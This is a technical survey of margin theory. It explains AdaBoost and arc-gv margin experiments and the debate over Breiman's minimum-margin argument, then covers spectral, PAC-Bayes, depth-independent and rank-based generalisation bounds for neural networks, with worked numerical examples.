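Suppose there are ten examples and the first classifier gets three wrong. Its edge is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and its voting weight is 0.42. The weights of the three errors rise from 0.1 to 0.167 each, and the other seven fall to 0.071. The three errors now make up half the total weight, so the same classifier would have an edge of zero in the next round, and the base learner has to find a different one.

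After several rounds, an example's weight is proportional to $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is its margin before the voting weights are rescaled. The examples with the smallest margins therefore carry the most weight, even when every example is already on the right side. This is why AdaBoost keeps changing its vote after the training error reaches zero. Schapire and colleagues proved that if every edge is at least $r$, the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$ after $T$ rounds is no more than

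$$\left((1-r)^{1-\theta}(1+r)^{1+\theta}\right)^{T/2}.$$

With $r = 0.4$ and 100 rounds, at most 0.016% of the examples have a margin of zero or less, and at most 1.1% have a margin of 0.1 or less. For margin thresholds above about 0.2, the bound does not shrink as rounds are added.

On the "letter" data, a single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. AdaBoost's test error fell to 3.1%, long after its training error had reached zero. Bagging, which trains each tree on a random resample and gives all trees an equal vote, reached 6.6% with 1,000 trees. Across three data sets, bagging gave as many as half of the training examples the maximum margin of 1, while AdaBoost raised the smallest margins and lowered the largest.

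### Breiman's arc-gv

If small margins are what matters, an algorithm that raises them further should do better. Breiman's arc-gv, published in 1999, is AdaBoost with one change. Let $\rho_t$ be the smallest training margin of the vote before round $t$, with $\rho_1 = 0$. Arc-gv sets

$$\alpha_t = \frac12\ln\frac{1+r_t}{1-r_t} - \frac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_t}{1-\rho_t}.$$

With an edge of 0.4 and a minimum margin of 0.2, arc-gv gives the base classifier a voting weight of 0.22, whereas AdaBoost gives it 0.42. The arc-gv weight falls to zero when the minimum margin equals the edge.

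Arc-gv drives the minimum margin to its largest possible value, which AdaBoost does not always reach. If some vote gives every example a margin of at least $\rho^*$, then the weighted average of these margins is at least $\rho^*$ under any weighting of the examples. That average is also an average of the edges of the vote's members, so at least one member has an edge of $\rho^*$ or more. If the base learner always finds the classifier with the largest edge, arc-gv therefore keeps adding classifiers with positive weight while its minimum margin is below $\rho^*$.

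Breiman had also proved a bound for votes with no small training margins, in which only the minimum margin depends on the vote. He ran AdaBoost and arc-gv for 100 rounds on decision trees with a fixed number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had the larger margins on 98% of the training data, according to *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* (2019), but it had the higher test error on almost every data set. Breiman concluded that pushing too hard for larger margins leads to overfitting. *On Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (Zhu, Huang and Yao, 2018) quotes this passage before reporting similar cases in deep networks.

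### The replication

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the experiment with 16-leaf trees. They needed 500 rounds, not 100, before arc-gv's margins were clearly higher. They used five two-class data sets and averaged over ten random training/test splits. Two of the sets, ocr17 and ocr49, contain handwritten digits (1 against 7, and 4 against 9). In each pair below, the first figure is for arc-gv and the second for AdaBoost.

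| Data set | Training / test examples | Minimum margin | Tree depth | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 630 / 69 | 0.64, 0.61 | 9.71, 7.86 | 3.04, 2.46 |
| Ionosphere | 315 / 36 | 0.97, 0.77 | 8.89, 7.23 | 7.69, 3.46 |
| ocr17 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 0.95, 0.88 | 7.47, 7.41 | 1.76, 0.96 |
| ocr49 | 1,000 / 5,000 | 0.53, 0.49 | 7.39, 6.70 | 2.38, 2.04 |
| Splice | 1,000 / 2,175 | 0.46, 0.42 | 7.12, 6.67 | 3.45, 3.18 |

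Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the higher test error on all five. Its whole margin distribution was higher too.

If $\mathcal{H}$ in the 1998 theorem is the set of all 16-leaf trees, both algorithms have the same number of examples and the same $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$. Arc-gv has the larger margins, so its bound is lower. By the slack argument, the bound on AdaBoost must exceed its true test error by at least the difference between the two algorithms' errors. On ionosphere this is 7.69 − 3.46 = 4.23 points. The estimate is rough because there are only 36 test examples, on which AdaBoost makes about 1.2 mistakes per trial and arc-gv about 2.8. On ocr17, the minimum slack is only 0.80 points, but the measurement is much more reliable because there are 5,000 test examples.

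The actual slack is far larger. If each test in a tree compares one of ionosphere's 34 features with one of 100 thresholds, there are about $10^{65}$ trees with 16 leaves. At the two minimum margins and $\delta = 0.01$, the exact form of the 1998 bound is then about 2.2 for arc-gv and 2.5 for AdaBoost. Both exceed 1, so neither limits the error rate. Schapire and colleagues had already remarked of Breiman's ionosphere result that the data set was much too small for their bounds to apply.

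### Do deeper trees explain the result?

Reyzin and Schapire replied that arc-gv had obtained its margins by using more complex base classifiers. All the trees had 16 leaves, but arc-gv's were deeper than AdaBoost's, with an average depth of 8.89 against 7.23 on ionosphere. A deep tree makes some predictions after a long series of tests, so it can single out a few training examples. The theorem's bound depends on the complexity of the base classifiers, so if arc-gv draws on a larger set of trees, its higher test error does not contradict the theorem.

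Counting trees by depth as well as by number of leaves does not make the bound for arc-gv higher than the bound for AdaBoost on ionosphere. Binary trees with 16 leaves have about 9.7 million shapes, of which 1.5 million have a depth of at most 7 and 5.4 million a depth of at most 9. Raising the depth limit from 7 to 9 therefore multiplies the number of trees by 3.5, which adds 1.3 to a log class size of about 147. Arc-gv's larger minimum margin has a much greater effect, reducing $1/\theta^2$ by 37%. At these margins, AdaBoost would have the lower bound only if arc-gv chose from more than $10^{37}$ times as many trees.

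Reyzin and Schapire also measured overfitting by comparing each tree's error on test and training examples. On ionosphere the gap was 9.9 points for arc-gv's trees and 8.9 for AdaBoost's, and it was larger for arc-gv on every data set. The gap can serve as a rough stand-in for the Rademacher complexity of the trees, which the later bounds divide by the margin. Compared with AdaBoost, arc-gv increased the gap by a greater factor than the minimum margin on breast cancer and ocr49, by about the same factor on splice, and by a smaller factor on ionosphere and ocr17. So tree complexity can explain arc-gv's higher test error on some of the data sets. This explanation is weakest on ocr17, where the two algorithms' trees have nearly the same depth and nearly the same gap (2.0 points for arc-gv against 1.9), but arc-gv's test error is almost twice as high.

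To remove the difference in complexity, Reyzin and Schapire then used decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Over 100 rounds and 100 trials, AdaBoost had the higher average margin on all five data sets, such as 0.20 against 0.09 on ionosphere and 0.36 against 0.14 on ocr17. Its test error was lower on four of the five, though never by more than 0.7 points. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five. Without deeper trees, arc-gv had larger margins at the bottom of the distribution but smaller ones elsewhere, so the 1998 theorem no longer gave it a clear advantage.

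The stump experiment is consistent with the margin theory but is a weak test of it. A strong test needs two voting classifiers built from equally complex base classifiers, one with larger margins throughout and a higher test error than the other. Reyzin and Schapire tried several other kinds of base classifier and found that AdaBoost had the higher average margin each time. They left open whether arc-gv could ever do better without more complex trees.

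### Changing only the voting weights

Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans had made a cleaner comparison in 1998. Their algorithm, LP-AdaBoost, runs AdaBoost, keeps its base classifiers, and uses linear programming to find the voting weights that maximise the minimum margin. AdaBoost and LP-AdaBoost therefore use the same base classifiers, so tree depth cannot explain any difference between them. LP-AdaBoost always had the larger minimum margin but usually had the higher test error. According to *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008), AdaBoost's margins were larger overall.

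Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, repeated this comparison on 17 data sets, with 100 rounds and 50 runs on each. The largest difference was on the Magic04 data set with eight-leaf trees, where LP-AdaBoost raised the minimum margin from −0.21 to −0.09 and the test error from 15.6% to 22.5%. Breiman's bound does not cover this case because it requires a positive minimum margin. Where both algorithms' minimum margins were positive, LP-AdaBoost's test error was at most 1.2 percentage points higher.

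These experiments are evidence against using the minimum margin to predict test error. They provide less evidence about the whole margin distribution, which LP-AdaBoost often makes worse.

### Bounds that use the whole distribution

In 2008 Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues argued in *On the Margin Explanation of Boosting Algorithms* that Reyzin and Schapire's reply was incomplete. Breiman's bound depended only on the minimum margin and was sharper than the 1998 theorem, so AdaBoost's better margin distribution did not refute him without a bound on the whole distribution that was sharper than his. It was also unclear what made one distribution better than another. Reyzin and Schapire had compared average margins, which do not appear in the 1998 theorem.

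Wang and colleagues therefore proved a new bound. For each share $q$ of the training examples, let $\theta(q)$ be the largest margin that all but a share $q$ of them exceed. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every vote has

$$\text{test error} \le \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}{m} + \min_q D^{-1}\big(q,\,u(\theta(q))\big),$$

where, in the 2011 version,

$$u(\theta) = \frac1m\left(\frac{8}{\theta^2}\ln\frac{2m^2}{\ln|\mathcal{H}|}\,\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|) + 2\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}\right).$$

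Here $D^{-1}(q,u)$ is the largest error rate $p$ for which the relative entropy $q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ is at most $u$. Relative entropy measures how implausible an observed error rate of $q$ would be if the true rate were $p$. The value of $\theta(q)$ at the best $q$ is called the *equilibrium margin*. Setting $q = 0$ gives the minimum margin, where the bound is already below Breiman's, and the bound at the best $q$ is at least as low.

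Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, the work that contains the k-th margin bound, reached the same goal with a bound that depends on exactly the same quantities as the 1998 theorem. In the running example, with a million base classifiers, $\delta = 0.01$ and every training margin equal to 1/4, the bounds come to:

| Training examples | Schapire and colleagues | Breiman | Equilibrium margin | Gao and Zhou |
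|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.22 | 1.17 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

Breiman's bound is sharper than the 1998 bound only for large samples, and in this example the crossover comes between four and five million training examples. With 1,000 examples, the largest training set in Reyzin and Schapire's experiments, all four bounds exceed 1. So Breiman's argument that the quantity in the sharper bound governs test error had little bearing on experiments of that size.

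Gao and Zhou called their result "a complete answer" to Breiman's doubt. It answers the argument that the minimum margin must be decisive because it gives the sharper bound, but it does not explain the experiment with 16-leaf trees, where arc-gv's whole margin distribution was higher than AdaBoost's. Any bound that depends only on the margin distribution, the sample size and $|\mathcal{H}|$, and that falls as margins grow, is lower for arc-gv in that experiment. Both new bounds have this form, so sharpening them cannot make them rank the two algorithms in the order of their test errors.

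The equilibrium-margin bound is also loose on real data. Because $D^{-1}(q,u)$ is never less than $q$, the bound is at least as large as the share $q$ that minimises it. In Wang and colleagues' results for AdaBoost with stumps, this share was above 45% on 11 of the 12 data sets with more than 1,000 examples, although the test errors on those 11 ranged from 3% to 23%. On the Image data set, the bound is at least 79.9% and the test error was 3.2%. Wang and colleagues concede that the bound exceeds 1/2 on most data sets and propose using it only to compare classifiers.

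When AdaBoost is compared with LP-AdaBoost, equilibrium margin theory predicts a lower error for the vote that has a larger equilibrium margin and no more examples below it. With stumps, the results agreed with this prediction on 11 of the 12 larger data sets and four of the five smaller ones. With eight-leaf trees, they agreed on eight of the 12 larger sets and only one of the five smaller ones. In several of the remaining cases, the theory made no prediction. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to the bound being loose on a few hundred examples and to measuring the trees' complexity by the number of possible trees, which was also the difficulty with arc-gv.

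Gao and Zhou also proved a bound that includes the average margin and a quantity related to the variance. The average margin alone does not determine test error, as they show with an example of three voting classifiers that have the same average margin but test errors of 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The algorithm MDBoost, from *Boosting through Optimization of Margin Distributions* (2009), maximises the average margin while minimising the variance, and Gao and Zhou cite experiments by its designers as support for their theorem.

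### Larger margins with shallower trees

More recent experiments have compared AdaBoost with gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the vote so far. One result supports the margin theory. *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting* describes a method that shrinks a large vote while preserving its margin distribution. The smaller vote had better margins and a lower test error than a vote of the same size trained directly with LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster.

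Grønlund and colleagues came closer to the hard test that Reyzin and Schapire had left open by training AdaBoost and LightGBM for 200 rounds with the same number of leaves per tree. On Forest Cover, which has about 250,000 training examples, AdaBoost's mean margin was 0.170 and LightGBM's was 0.028. AdaBoost's margins were also larger at every rank where either algorithm's margin was non-negative. But AdaBoost's test error was higher, at 3.31% against 2.91%. The standard deviation across runs was below 0.04 points, so chance does not explain the difference. LightGBM's trees were deeper, with a mean depth of 13.9 against 12.4, so measuring tree complexity by depth would favour AdaBoost further. By the slack argument, the k-th margin bound on LightGBM must be at least 0.4 points above its true error. LightGBM also had a smaller mean margin and lower test error on the three other data sets.

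LightGBM's margins are smaller because its trees output values close to zero on most examples, while AdaBoost's trees always output +1 or −1. Only about one in 5,000 of LightGBM's predictions was larger than 0.95 in absolute value. If the first tree correctly outputs 1 on an example and the next $t-1$ trees, with equal weight, output 0, the example's margin falls from 1 to $1/t$. This happens because each tree adds to the total weight that the margin is divided by, even though none of them predicted the wrong label.

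The refined bound of Grønlund and colleagues accounts for how much the trees' outputs vary around the vote. It replaces the $1/\theta^2$ in the k-th margin bound with the larger of $1/\theta$ and $M/\theta^2$, where $M$ is an average of this variance over the training examples, weighted towards the largest values. If there are $1/\theta$ trees with equal weight, and on each example one tree outputs the correct label and the others output 0, the variance on every example is $\theta(1-\theta)$. The penalty is then about $1/\theta$ instead of $1/\theta^2$. With a margin of 0.01, this is 100 instead of 10,000.

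On Forest Cover, $M$ was 0.969 for AdaBoost and 0.025 for LightGBM. That is a factor of 39, and the squared mean margins differ by a factor of 37 in the other direction, so the two effects nearly cancel. The refined penalty was slightly lower for LightGBM, as was its test error. Grønlund and colleagues report that the theory also matches the order of the errors on the other three data sets. They devised the bound after seeing the old bound fail on Forest Cover, and they describe the agreement as suggestive, not as proof that small predictions are the real explanation.

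## Proofs for neural networks

Researchers returned to margins in deep learning theory in 2017, soon after Zhang and colleagues had trained networks on random labels. That result did not rule out margin bounds, and networks also resembled boosting in two ways. A network's test error can keep falling after its training error reaches zero, as it can in boosting, and its weights keep growing, much as AdaBoost's vote grows with each round.

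### Why training enlarges margins

Training usually minimises a loss that never reaches zero. With two labels, the logistic loss on an example with raw margin $s$ is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, which is close to $e^{-s}$ when $s$ is large. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Only their direction affects the classifier's decisions, and Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out which direction the weights approach in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

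An example with margin $s$ contributes to a step in proportion to $e^{-s}$. If two examples have margins of 1 and 3, the first counts about seven times as much as the second. If the weights double in length, the margins become 2 and 6, and the first example counts about 55 times as much. In the long run, the examples with the smallest margins almost entirely determine the direction. AdaBoost weights its examples in the same way, and one can describe it as lowering the exponential loss one voting weight at a time.

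For a linear classifier on data that some linear classifier separates perfectly, Soudry and colleagues proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the solution of the support vector machine and $\rho(t)$ grows at most as fast as $\ln\ln t$. The direction of $w(t)$ therefore converges to the one with the largest minimum margin relative to the length of the weights, although nothing in the loss mentions that length. Convergence is very slow. The normalised margin falls short of its maximum by an amount of order $1/\ln t$, so halving the shortfall after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Meanwhile the loss falls much faster, as $1/t$. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this is why it can help to continue training when the loss is already tiny, even if the loss on held-out examples is rising. They also stress that the result is specific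 to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam may favour a different solution.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^\ell$. ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero, have this property if they have $\ell$ layers and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). Lyu and Li divide the minimum margin by $\|w\|^\ell$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the vector of all the weights. This normalised margin can dip briefly, so they track a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss is $\ln(1/\mathcal{L})/\|w\|^\ell$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total training loss. For $m$ examples with minimum margin $q$, the total loss lies between $e^{-q}$ and $me^{-q}$, so the two versions differ by at most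 $\ln m/\|w\|^\ell$, which vanishes as the weights grow. Once the total loss is below 1, which means that every training example is classified correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases. The proof covers ReLU networks only for infinitely small training steps, and it requires smoother networks for ordinary steps.

In practice the normalised margin can increase very little during training. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a constant step size, the margin was still rising after 10,000 passes through the data, but had reached only about 0.00018. Increasing the step size as the loss fell raised it to 0.0012.

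The theorem also guarantees less about the final margin than its linear counterpart. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, points out that directions that do not maximise the margin can also satisfy these conditions, and that the behaviour of networks without the scaling property, such as residual networks, was not well understood. According to *Position* (2026), one would expect the normalised margin in the last hidden layer's features of a more complex model to keep rising after the training error reaches zero, and the final classifier to turn towards a maximum-margin solution.

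Lyu and Li normalise margins differently from the generalisation bounds, but the two normalisations are related. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms is at most $\|w\|^\ell/\ell^{\ell/2}$. The product of their spectral norms is no larger, because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm. When Lyu and Li's normalised margin rises, so does a lower bound on the margin divided by either product. The normalised margin in a generalisation bound may be well above this lower bound, so it can still fall while the lower bound rises.

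### The spectral bound

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), the quantity that normalises the margin is the spectral complexity of the network. A network with $\ell$ layers multiplies its input by a weight matrix $A_1$, applies a fixed nonlinear function, multiplies by $A_2$, and so on. Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of $A_i$, the most it can stretch a vector. Let $M_i$ be a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero or the initial weights. The number $b_i$ measures how far $A_i$ is from $M_i$. To compute it, one takes the length of each row of $A_i - M_i$ and adds up the lengths (the (2,1) norm). Each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. If the nonlinear functions never increase distances, as is true of ReLU, the spectral complexity is

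$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\left(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\theta > 0$ then satisfy

$$\text{test error} \le L_\theta + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|\,S\,\ln h}{\theta\,m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

$L_\theta$ is again the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\theta$, $h$ is the largest width of any layer, $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and further logarithms. If every input has length 1, $\|X\| = \sqrt{m}$ and the main term is $S\ln h/(\theta\sqrt{m})$. The numbers of layers, units and classes enter the bound only through the logarithms and the norms.

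Dividing by $S$ is essential. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a bound using unnormalised margins would be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small without changing the test error.

### The proof, and where it gives ground

The proof resembles the one for votes, which approximated a large vote with a small random one. Here a finite list of rounded networks, called a *cover*, approximates all networks with given norms. The proof must show that every network with those norms gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list, and that the list is not too long.

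The proof begins with a single layer whose inputs have a total length of $\|Z\|$, measured in the same way as $\|X\|$. After rescaling, the weight matrix is a weighted average of matrices that each have only one non-zero entry. The average of $k$ of these, drawn at random, can reproduce the layer's outputs to within $\epsilon$ if $k$ is about $b^2\|Z\|^2/\epsilon^2$. Each draw has at most $2h^2$ possible results, one for each position and sign, so a list of all the possible averages needs at most $(2h^2)^k$ entries. This count does not distinguish between matrices with the same norm, whether or not training could produce them.

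The next step is to bound the effect of the rounding errors on the network's output. An error made in layer $i$ passes through layers $i+1$ to $\ell$, each of which multiplies its norm by at most that layer's spectral norm. The inputs to layer $i$ have passed through the earlier layers, so their norm is at most $\|X\|$ times the product of those layers' spectral norms. Together, the two bounds contribute the product of the spectral norms of all layers except the $i$-th.

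Most of the slack that grows with depth comes from multiplying the spectral norms of the layers. The product is exact only if the same vector lies in the direction of greatest stretch at every layer. Suppose six linear layers act on two coordinates, where the odd layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even layers do the opposite. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 64, but each pair of layers leaves the input unchanged. The product also overestimates the stretch for random matrices. A square matrix with 1,024 rows of independent random entries and a spectral norm of 2 usually leaves the length of a given vector about the same, and ReLU then removes about half of the squared length. After five such matrices, with ReLU between them, an input of length 1 has a length of about 0.25, while the product of spectral norms allows a length of 32.

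The proof then adds up the errors from all layers as if they pointed in the same direction. It divides the permitted total error among the layers so as to make the whole list as short as possible, which is where the powers of 2/3 come from. The logarithm of the number of rounded networks is at most

$$\frac{\|X\|^2\ln(2h^2)}{\epsilon^2}\left(\prod_i s_i\right)^2\left(\sum_i\left(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\right)^{2/3}\right)^3,$$

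which is $S^2$ times the first fraction.

The last step turns this count into a bound on the test error. The proof uses the same sloping loss as in the linear case. A change in the scores can change the margin by twice as much, so the slope contributes a factor of $2/\theta$. Adding up covers at finer and finer scales contributes $12 \times 1.5\ln m$, and the theorem that relates Rademacher complexity to error contributes another factor of 2. Together these give a factor of $72\ln m/\theta$, which a final union bound over all possible norms and margins doubles.

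Some of this slack is unavoidable if a bound depends on spectral norms alone. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for unit-length inputs, the set of ReLU networks whose product of spectral norms is at most $r$ has a Rademacher complexity of at least order $r/\sqrt{m}$. The set contains networks whose layers all stretch the same direction by their full spectral norm, and these behave like linear classifiers with a weight vector of length $r$. The lower bound does not include the second factor of $S$, so it does not show whether that factor is necessary.

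### A worked example

For example, a network might have five layers of width 1,024, each with a spectral norm of 2 and a ratio $b_i/s_i$ of 20. It is trained on 50,000 inputs of length 1, and every training margin is at least 10. The product of the spectral norms is 32, and the second factor is $5^{3/2} \times 20 = 224$, so $S$ is about 7,155. Dividing by $\theta\sqrt{m} = 2{,}236$ gives a main term of 3.2, and multiplying by $\ln 1{,}024 = 6.9$ gives 22. The bound on the error rate is about 2,200%, even without the constants. Using the constant $72\ln m$ and the logarithm $\ln(2h)$ from the proof raises it to about 1.9 million percent.

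Larger margins cannot make the bound useful in this example. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the output vector, which is at most 32. Even the largest possible margin, 45, leaves a main term of 0.71 before the logarithm. If the norms and margins stayed the same, reducing the main term from 22 to 0.1 would take about 2.5 billion examples, but on real data the norms grow with the sample size.

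The ratio of 20 is also optimistic. A layer has this ratio if 20 of its 1,024 units have incoming weight vectors that are perpendicular and equally long, and all other weights are zero. For a matrix of independent random entries, the ratio is about 512, because the length of each of the 1,024 rows is about half the spectral norm. The main term is then 82, or about 570 with the factor $\ln h$ included. Setting $M_i$ to the initial weights removes the random starting matrix from $b_i$, which helps if training moves the weights only a little.

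In the example, a margin of 10 requires an output of length at least 7.1, so the product of 32 overstates the length of the outputs by a factor of at most 4.5. There is no similar check on how much the later layers amplify rounding errors, which have no particular reason to lie in the directions those layers stretch most.

### Margins of trained networks

Bartlett and colleagues used their theorem to choose a normalisation for comparing margin distributions, but did not report the value of the bound for a trained network. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, by plain gradient descent on small batches, without weight decay or other regularisation. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins at the end of training looked similar for true and random labels. Dividing the margins by $S\|X\|/m$ separated the distributions, with larger margins for true labels.

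Other comparisons mostly gave the expected order. Normalised margins were far larger on MNIST, where many methods have a test error of about 1%, than on CIFAR-10. Margins on CIFAR-10 were smaller with random labels than with true labels. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, margins were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues point to the high test error on CIFAR-100, but a network that has learned anything about the 100 classes still predicts better than one trained on random labels, which can only guess.

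They also followed the network during training. The product of the spectral norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap across the two sets of labels, but kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margin distribution. In a separate test, adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed the predicted label for 5.86% of the 100 images with the smallest margins, and for 0.04% of images with large margins.

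The plots compare only trends, because they leave out the logarithms and constants and rescale some of the curves. They show that normalised margins can reflect a task's difficulty under ordinary training, but not whether larger margins cause the smaller generalisation gap. Training that sets the margin directly can reverse the order of true and random labels.

### Bounds that change the weight norms

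*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) replaced the covering argument with a shorter PAC-Bayes argument. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average error of a randomised classifier, and it grows with the distance between the classifier's distribution and a prior fixed before the data are seen. The proof randomises the network by adding normally distributed noise to every weight. If, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes no score by more than a quarter of $\theta$, a bound on the noisy network gives a bound on the original one. A larger margin permits more noise, which brings the noisy network closer to the prior and lowers the bound.

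The permitted noise is small, because the proof again multiplies the spectral norms of all the layers. For the five random matrices in the worked example, with a margin of 10, it has a standard deviation of about 0.00003, whereas a typical weight is about 0.03. The second factor of the resulting bound is

$$\ell\left(\sum_i \frac{h f_i^2}{s_i^2}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $f_i$ is the Frobenius norm of $A_i$. This factor is never smaller than the one in $S$ when the reference matrices are zero. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the covering bound is strictly better than theirs, so the gain was a simpler proof.

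Depth was the concern of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. The second factor of $S$ is at least $\ell^{3/2}$ when the reference matrices are zero, so with 50,000 examples the spectral bound becomes trivial at about 37 layers, even if the product of the spectral norms divided by the margin is only 1. An older kind of bound used the product of Frobenius norms, but with an extra factor of $2^\ell$. Its proof removes one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity, and each removal costs a factor of 2. Golowich and colleagues apply the same steps to the exponential of the complexity and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then add up inside the logarithm, as $\ln 2^\ell = \ell\ln 2$, and after a final optimisation only a factor of about $\sqrt{\ell}$ remains:

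$$\text{complexity} \le \frac{R\left(\sqrt{2\ell\ln 2} + 1\right)\prod_i f_i}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $R$ is the largest input length. For five layers, the depth factor falls from 32 to 3.6.

Golowich and colleagues can also remove the depth factor completely. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, a very deep network must have a layer that is nearly of rank one. Such a layer passes on little more than a single number, so a shallow network followed by a function of one variable can approximate the whole network. The resulting bound shrinks more slowly, at the rate $m^{-1/4}$ instead of $m^{-1/2}$. Golowich and colleagues describe the condition on the norms as quite restrictive in practice, since the product grows as $2^\ell$ even if each Frobenius norm is only 2. They also proved that the product of norms is generally unavoidable in such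 bounds, and that limiting only the spectral norms leaves a factor of at least $\sqrt{h}$.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that does not depend on the size of the network and uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, with spectral norms for the others. The bound builds on a result for linear predictors whose weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of at most $F$. For these predictors, a sample size that guarantees accuracy $\epsilon$ regardless of the dimensions must be exponential in $F^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms in the exponent. With $F = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is of order 100, so a bound that is independent of size is not necessarily useful at realistic sample sizes.

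In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) start from evidence that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. They consider the earlier norm-based bounds largely vacuous. Their proof splits each weight matrix into a part with a few large singular values, which it handles by counting parameters, and a remainder with small norms. A parameter $p$ between 0 and 2 sets the balance between the two parts, and one can choose it for each layer after training. Inside the square root of the bound, the product of spectral norms is raised to the power $2p/(p+2)$, which is 0 at $p = 0$ and 1 at $p = 2$. The corresponding exponent in the 2017 bound is 2. At $p = 0$, the bound for matrices of rank $r$ is of order $\sqrt{hr\ell^2/m}$, compared with $\sqrt{h^2\ell^2/m}$ from parameter counting alone.

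The table gives the main terms for the worked example, omitting constants and logarithms and setting the reference matrices to zero. One column is for layers with 20 active units each, and the other is for random matrices.

| Bound | 20 active units per layer | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | 23 | 23 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 3.2 | 82 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 23 | 82 |
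| Golowich and colleagues | 57 | 34,000 |
| Ledent and colleagues, $p = 0$ | 3.2 | 23 |

All these values are vacuous. For random matrices, all three bounds based on norms are worse than counting parameters. The rank bound is more robust than the spectral bound to how a layer spreads its weights. If a layer of rank 20 spreads them evenly over all 1,024 units, the ratio $b_i/s_i$ rises from 20 to 143, which raises the spectral term to 23 and leaves the rank term at 3.2. But at $p = 0$ the margin and the product of spectral norms appear in the rank bound only in logarithms. The bound is then essentially a parameter count, so larger margins no longer tighten it noticeably.

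### Bounds that measure the network on the data

A different way to reduce the slack is to measure how strongly the layers stretch the actual training inputs. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, changed the definition of the margin for this purpose. Their *all-layer margin* of an example $x$, written $a(x)$ here, is the size of the smallest disturbance that makes the network misclassify it, where the disturbance may act on every layer at once. The disturbance at layer $i$ is a vector $\delta_i$ times the length of the layer's input, and the total size is $\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2}$. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, this is the ordinary margin. Every network with zero training error has, with high probability,

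$$\text{test error} \lesssim \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt{m}}\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{1}{a(x_j)^2}}\;\ln^2 m,$$

plus a small term, where $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$ by itself. The complexities of the layers add up and do not multiply.

The sum arises because replacing a layer with a slightly different one changes the all-layer margin by at most the distance between the two layers, whatever the later layers do. This is because a disturbance at that layer, no larger than that distance, can cancel the difference exactly. In the 2017 proof, the later layers could multiply the effect of the same replacement on the scores.

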